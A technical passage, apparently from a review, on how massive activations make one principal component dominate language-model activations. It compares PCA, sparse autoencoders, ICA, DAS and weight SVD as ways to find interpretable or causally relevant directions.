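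The rogue dimensions had unusually high variance as well as large means, so they can still affect PCA after it subtracts the mean. When Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the mean, one to three coordinates still drove the differences in similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Large values in these coordinates often occurred at the first position of the text or at a full stop. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in these layers barely changed the models' predictions.

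Earlier work found a similar pattern in word embeddings. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that the top few components encoded word frequency rather than meaning, and that removing them along with the mean improved results on later tasks. Timkey and van Schijndel had more consistent success with standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After standardisation, similarities agreed better with human judgements of word meaning in almost all layers. Standardisation works well when only a few coordinates cause the problem, but it doesn't remove a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

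### Massive activations

In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction holds nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component's share across ten models ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early layers write these values into the residual stream, where they help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content.

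Very few tokens can produce this effect. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 along some direction and the others have zero. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the activations otherwise have a variance of one in each of 768 dimensions, this direction accounts for about 93% of the total variance.

PC1's dominance arises in training and varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance at the embedding, 93% for several layers starting at the fourth, and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it accounted for about 4% to 5% throughout.

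PC1 contains almost no information about what the text says. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news article. Using PC1 alone, the classifiers had an average accuracy between 38% and 40% in each of eight models, compared with about 35% for random guessing. Using the full activations, they reached 79% to 86%, and removing PC1 made almost no difference. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 scores had a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector, much as Lee found in Gemma 3 4B.

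The models still depend on this direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced every PC1 score with the average score, Qwen's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token, while removing a random direction raised it only to 2.59. Llama-3.1-8B's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average score for each token position, Llama's loss returned to 2.60, so in that model position alone was enough to restore the loss. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) likewise compares massive activations to bias terms that don't depend on the input, and reports that setting even the largest few to zero makes models collapse. Timkey and van Schijndel's result differs, probably because they edited the last layers, after which little or no attention remains to be disrupted.

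### How a dominant component hides error

A dominant PC1 also distorts the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the usual score for a reconstruction. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. Errors along PC1 and errors perpendicular to it add up without overlap, so

FVU(total) = w × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest).

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible. The total FVU is then about (1 − w) times the FVU of the rest, which understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 1/(1 − w). In GPT-2, w is 0.9685, so the factor is about 32.

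Qwen is the extreme case. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1. PC1 held 99.888% of the variance in the test data, so if the SAEs reconstructed PC1 perfectly, the fraction of variance they missed outside it would be 893 times the fraction they missed overall. The measured ratio was 891.5. Reconstructing PC1 alone would explain nearly 99.9% of the total variance but none of the variance outside PC1.

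PC1 also made the SAEs' features less reproducible. An SAE can build PC1 from infinitely many sets of features whose components perpendicular to PC1 cancel, and Delisle and Tan found that each training run used a different set. They ranked features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

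### Removing the dominant direction

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur. Delisle and Tan recomputed PCA after doing so, with these results for PC1's share of the variance:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
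| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Dropping the first token works in GPT-2 and Llama, where the massive activations are mainly at the first position, but it hardly works in Qwen or Pythia. Even in Llama, it depends on the special token that normally opens each text. Without that token, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after the researchers dropped the first token. In Gemma, PC1's share fell to 15% only when they left out all special tokens.

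Filtering activations by length doesn't require knowing where the massive ones occur. In two layers of Qwen3-8B, removing the longest 0.8% of activations reduced PC1's share of the variance from more than 99% to less than 3%. The cutoff needs checking in each layer. In a later layer, a limit of 20 times the median length removed almost no activations and left PC1 with 75% of the variance, while a limit of 10 times the median reduced its share to 8%.

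Delisle and Tan's solution is to subtract the PC1 part of every activation before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction, so that the model keeps the signal it depends on. In the models where PC1 had made the top features unstable, the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In PCA, subtracting PC1 only makes PC2 the first component. The remaining components are still orthogonal and ordered by variance, so they can mix features as in the two- and three-feature examples.

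## Comparisons with sparse autoencoders and with decompositions of weights

Sparse autoencoders clearly outperform PCA on the same activations in tests of how easily a language model can describe a direction in words, and of how well an activation can be reconstructed from a few directions. This advantage mostly disappears when the task is to find the directions that control a particular variable in the model's computation.

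### Describing directions in words

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAE features with principal components, ICA directions, random directions and the raw coordinates of the residual stream. The model was Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. They scored 150 directions per method with an automated procedure from OpenAI:

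1. Record how strongly the direction is active on each token of up to 50,000 short text fragments.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activity and ask it what the direction responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 only this description and have it predict the activity on ten other fragments, five with strong activity and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. This is the direction's score.

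In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher on average than principal components or any other alternative. The lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE offered little improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the output often explains late features better than the input does, and GPT-4 was given only the input.

ICA might have done better with more data. It converged slowly, so the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activations, while PCA had as many as the SAEs. ICA was still the best of the alternatives, which fits the argument that the covariance matrix is not enough to identify features. Among the SAE features, the score correlated at only 0.02 with the variance of a feature's activity, but at about 0.2 with its skew, which is high for the rarely active directions that ICA favours.

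The average over 150 components also hides differences between them. In earlier experiments on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M (MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), the first 30 or so of 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the later ones were no more interpretable than individual neurons.

SAE features have an advantage unrelated to their directions. Each is inactive below a threshold, whereas a principal component is active on everything to one side of the origin. To control for this, Cunningham and colleagues allowed only K principal components or ICA directions to be active on any token, with K equal to the average number of active SAE features. This limit closed at most a small fraction of the gap.

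A more serious doubt concerns the score itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used a related score, which measures how well a language model can use a description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, SAEs scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that tokens no longer had consistent representations.

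Much of the score can therefore come from regularities in the text, which even a random network preserves. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens, while features from the trained models became less token-specific in later layers. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random models at small sizes such as Pythia-70M, so their result does not invalidate the earlier comparison. But the SAE may have outscored PCA partly because a direction that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

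Cunningham and colleagues also ran a causal test using indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on one of these sentences and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". Then they edited the residual stream for the first sentence at layer 11. For a direction f with activity c in the first sentence and c̄ in the second, the edit adds (c̄ − c)f. A search algorithm chose the order in which to add directions, separately for each method.

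Patching with the SAE took fewer directions and smaller edits than patching with PCA to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, PCA can eventually get closer. Its components form a complete orthogonal basis, so patching all of them copies the "Vanessa" sentence's activations exactly. Patching SAE features leaves the reconstruction errors in place, and the sparser dictionaries ended further from the target predictions.

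### Rebuilding activations

Delisle and Tan compared PCA and SAE reconstructions that used 64 numbers per activation. They measured only the variance outside PC1 so that massive activations would not dominate the result. Fixed PCA used PC2 to PC65 for every token, while adaptive PCA used the 64 components other than PC1 with the largest scores on each token. The SAE used 64 features per token from a dictionary with four times as many features as the activations had dimensions. The SAE also had to reconstruct PC1 from its 64 numbers, so the comparison if anything favours PCA.

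| Model | FVU, fixed PCA | FVU, adaptive PCA | FVU, SAE | Share of gap closed by adaptive PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 45% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 31% |

Part of the SAE's advantage over PCA comes from using different directions for different tokens. PCA can do this too, and in GPT-2 that alone closes about 45% of the gap. The rest comes from the SAE's larger set of learned directions.

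The example of three equally common features at 120 degrees shows both effects. Suppose each method can use only one number per input, and the input contains only the second feature, f₂. If the PCA axes are f₁ and its perpendicular, the scores are −0.5 and 0.87. Always keeping the first score leaves 75% of the squared length unexplained, keeping the larger score leaves 25%, and using a dictionary that contains f₂ leaves 0%.

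Even when an SAE and adaptive PCA use the same number of coefficients, the SAE's description takes somewhat more information because it selects them from a larger set. In GPT-2, recording which 64 of the 3,072 SAE features are active takes about 440 bits, while recording which 64 of the 767 remaining components adaptive PCA uses takes only about 310.

PCA reconstructs activations exactly if it keeps all the components instead of 64, because VVᵀ is then the identity matrix and x̄ + VVᵀ(x − x̄) = x. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used this full-rank version as a baseline in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. They fitted PCA on 200 million activations and treated every component as an SAE feature.

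The baseline reconstructs activations perfectly because it only rotates the axes. However, an activation's score on a component is almost never exactly zero, so each activation in Gemma-2-2B needs about 2,304 non-zero numbers, while researchers typically use SAEs with 20 to 200 active features.

The low FVU of the SAEs in the table is weak evidence that their features are the right ones, even if few features are active at a time. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation from a single feature and reveal nothing about the model. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but were better at detecting and separating concepts.

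SAEBench also compares PCA and SAEs on measures that do not depend on reconstruction. In a test with automatically written descriptions, the Gemma Scope SAEs were significantly more interpretable than principal components, MLP neurons or raw coordinates. Another test, sparse probing, selects the k directions whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a linear classifier on only those directions. The SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially as k rose from one to five.

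### Controlling one variable

A direction that is easy to describe may still not be the one the model uses. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested how well different methods locate a variable that the model is supposed to compute, such as the continent of a city:

1. Write down a simple causal model of the task, with the variable as one of its parts.
2. Run the language model on a base prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, and save the activation at one layer and token for each.
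3. Express both activations in the method's features. Replace the selected features of the base activation with their values from the counterfactual one, convert the result back, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the causal model predicts when only the chosen variable changes.

The researchers selected the features by training a mask that marks each one as swapped or kept, to maximize matches on training examples. PCA supplies the axes here, but the selection doesn't use its ranking by variance, so the mask can select a component with very little variance. The researchers also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the same kind of supervision to learn the directions themselves.

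ARC (Easy) consists of school science questions with four possible answers. MCQA has the same format, but its questions ask for the colour of an object, which the prompt already states. In both tasks, the two variables are the position of the correct answer and the answer letter. RAVEL asks about the continent, country and language of cities, and a good method must change one of these without changing the others.

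The table gives the percentage of matches in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers:

| Task and variable | Raw coordinates | PCA | SAE | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, answer | 82 | 78 | 70 | 88 |
| ARC, position | 63 | 64 | 54 | 76 |
| MCQA, answer | 84 | 57 | 73 | 95 |
| MCQA, position | 63 | 52 | 51 | 77 |
| RAVEL, continent | 66 | 63 | 64 | 75 |
| RAVEL, country | 53 | 47 | 49 | 57 |
| RAVEL, language | 54 | 50 | 53 | 62 |

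On ARC, PCA beat the SAEs for both variables in Gemma and again in Llama-3.1-8B, where the margins were 10 and 17 points. On MCQA, the SAEs beat PCA in three of the four comparisons across the two models. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA did worse there because MCQA provided only about 100 examples. A hundred centred activations span at most 99 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and PCA cannot find directions outside that span. The SAEs did not have this problem because they came from public collections and had already been trained on large amounts of text.

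The averages also don't show how much the results depend on the layer. With each method at its best layer, PCA matched or beat the SAEs in all four MCQA comparisons. For Gemma's answer variable, PCA scored 96% and the SAEs 90%. But swapping the entire activation scored 100% at its best layer, so a high score there does not show that a method has isolated the variable.

Averaged over layers, the SAEs never beat the raw coordinates, and PCA beat them only for the position variable in ARC and, very slightly, for one variable in indirect object identification. On a two-digit addition task, no method produced convincing evidence of a variable for carrying the one.

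On RAVEL, SAEs scored one to three points higher than PCA for all three variables in both Gemma and Llama, although the paper's summary calls SAEs the worst method "across the board" apart from swapping the whole activation. The safer conclusion is that neither SAE features nor principal components match DAS, which is consistent with the strong performance of supervised directions in AxBench.

### Using PCA to prepare data for an SAE

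PCA can also serve as a first step in training an SAE. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, as ICA does, so that every component had a variance of one. They trained the SAE on the whitened activations and reversed the whitening before computing the reconstruction error.

In tests from SAEBench, whitening raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on a single feature from 0.757 to 0.812 for ReLU SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, and from 0.754 to 0.809 for Top-K SAEs, which fix the number of active features. The share of variance explained fell by about four percentage points for both.

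Two further tests measured whether switching off 20 features removed one concept without damaging others. Whitening raised the scores of ReLU SAEs from 0.176 to 0.271 on one test and from 0.021 to 0.098 on the other. It did not significantly change the scores of Top-K SAEs, which even without whitening were higher on average (0.311 and 0.141) than those of the whitened ReLU SAEs. The gains may therefore come partly from correcting a weakness of the ReLU design.

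Whitening has a particular benefit where massive activations dominate, because it reduces PC1's variance to that of every other component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening lowered the reconstruction error outside PC1 by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% from handling PC1 separately. But it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, whereas handling PC1 separately lowered the total error. Whitening also amplifies components with very little variance, and Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the SAE may use part of its capacity on noise in those directions.

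### Singular vectors of weight matrices

All these methods need recorded activations. Researchers can instead apply the singular value decomposition to the network's weights, which requires no data. The decomposition of a weight matrix is W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are input directions, the uᵢ are output directions and the σᵢ are singular values. A large σᵢ means that the matrix strongly amplifies inputs along vᵢ, but the activations may vary little along that direction.

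If the inputs have covariance C, the outputs have covariance WCWᵀ, and the variance along uᵢ is σᵢ²vᵢᵀCvᵢ. Suppose the singular values are 3 and 1, and the inputs have variances of 1 and 100 along the corresponding directions. The output variances are then 9 × 1 = 9 and 1 × 100 = 100. The direction with the smaller singular value produces most of the variation, so discarding it could do more damage. If the inputs are white, C is the identity matrix and the principal components of the outputs are the output singular vectors of W, so the rankings by singular value and by variance must agree.

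In 2022, researchers began reading the singular vectors of transformer weights as lists of tokens. For each attention head, they decomposed the product of the value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes to the residual stream for each token it attends to. Multiplying an output singular vector by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. Many of the lists had a recognisable theme, and the same approach worked on MLP weights.

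Singular vectors are not unique when their singular values are equal. If σ₁ = σ₂, applying the same rotation to the pair u₁, u₂ and the pair v₁, v₂ leaves W unchanged, and when the values are merely close, a little noise in the weights can mix the vectors. PCA has the same problem with equal eigenvalues. The problem may not be severe in practice, since the singular values in the attention heads declined roughly exponentially instead of clustering. The number of vectors is a firmer limit, because a head that works in 64 dimensions has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors with non-zero singular values, so the decomposition cannot separate more than 64 superposed features.

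A recognisable theme in a list of words also does not show that the model performs a complex operation on their meaning, because the theme may only reflect which words tend to occur together. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies the SVD only to counts of how often each word occurs in each document, and it too produces dimensions with recognisable themes.

Editing the weights is a more direct test. Removing a single singular direction mainly affected tokens with meanings similar to those in its list, which supports the interpretation. Changing the model's final output was harder, apparently because many layers do similar work and can compensate for the loss. The weights alone also don't show which directions a particular input will activate, so explaining the model's response to a given prompt still requires activations.
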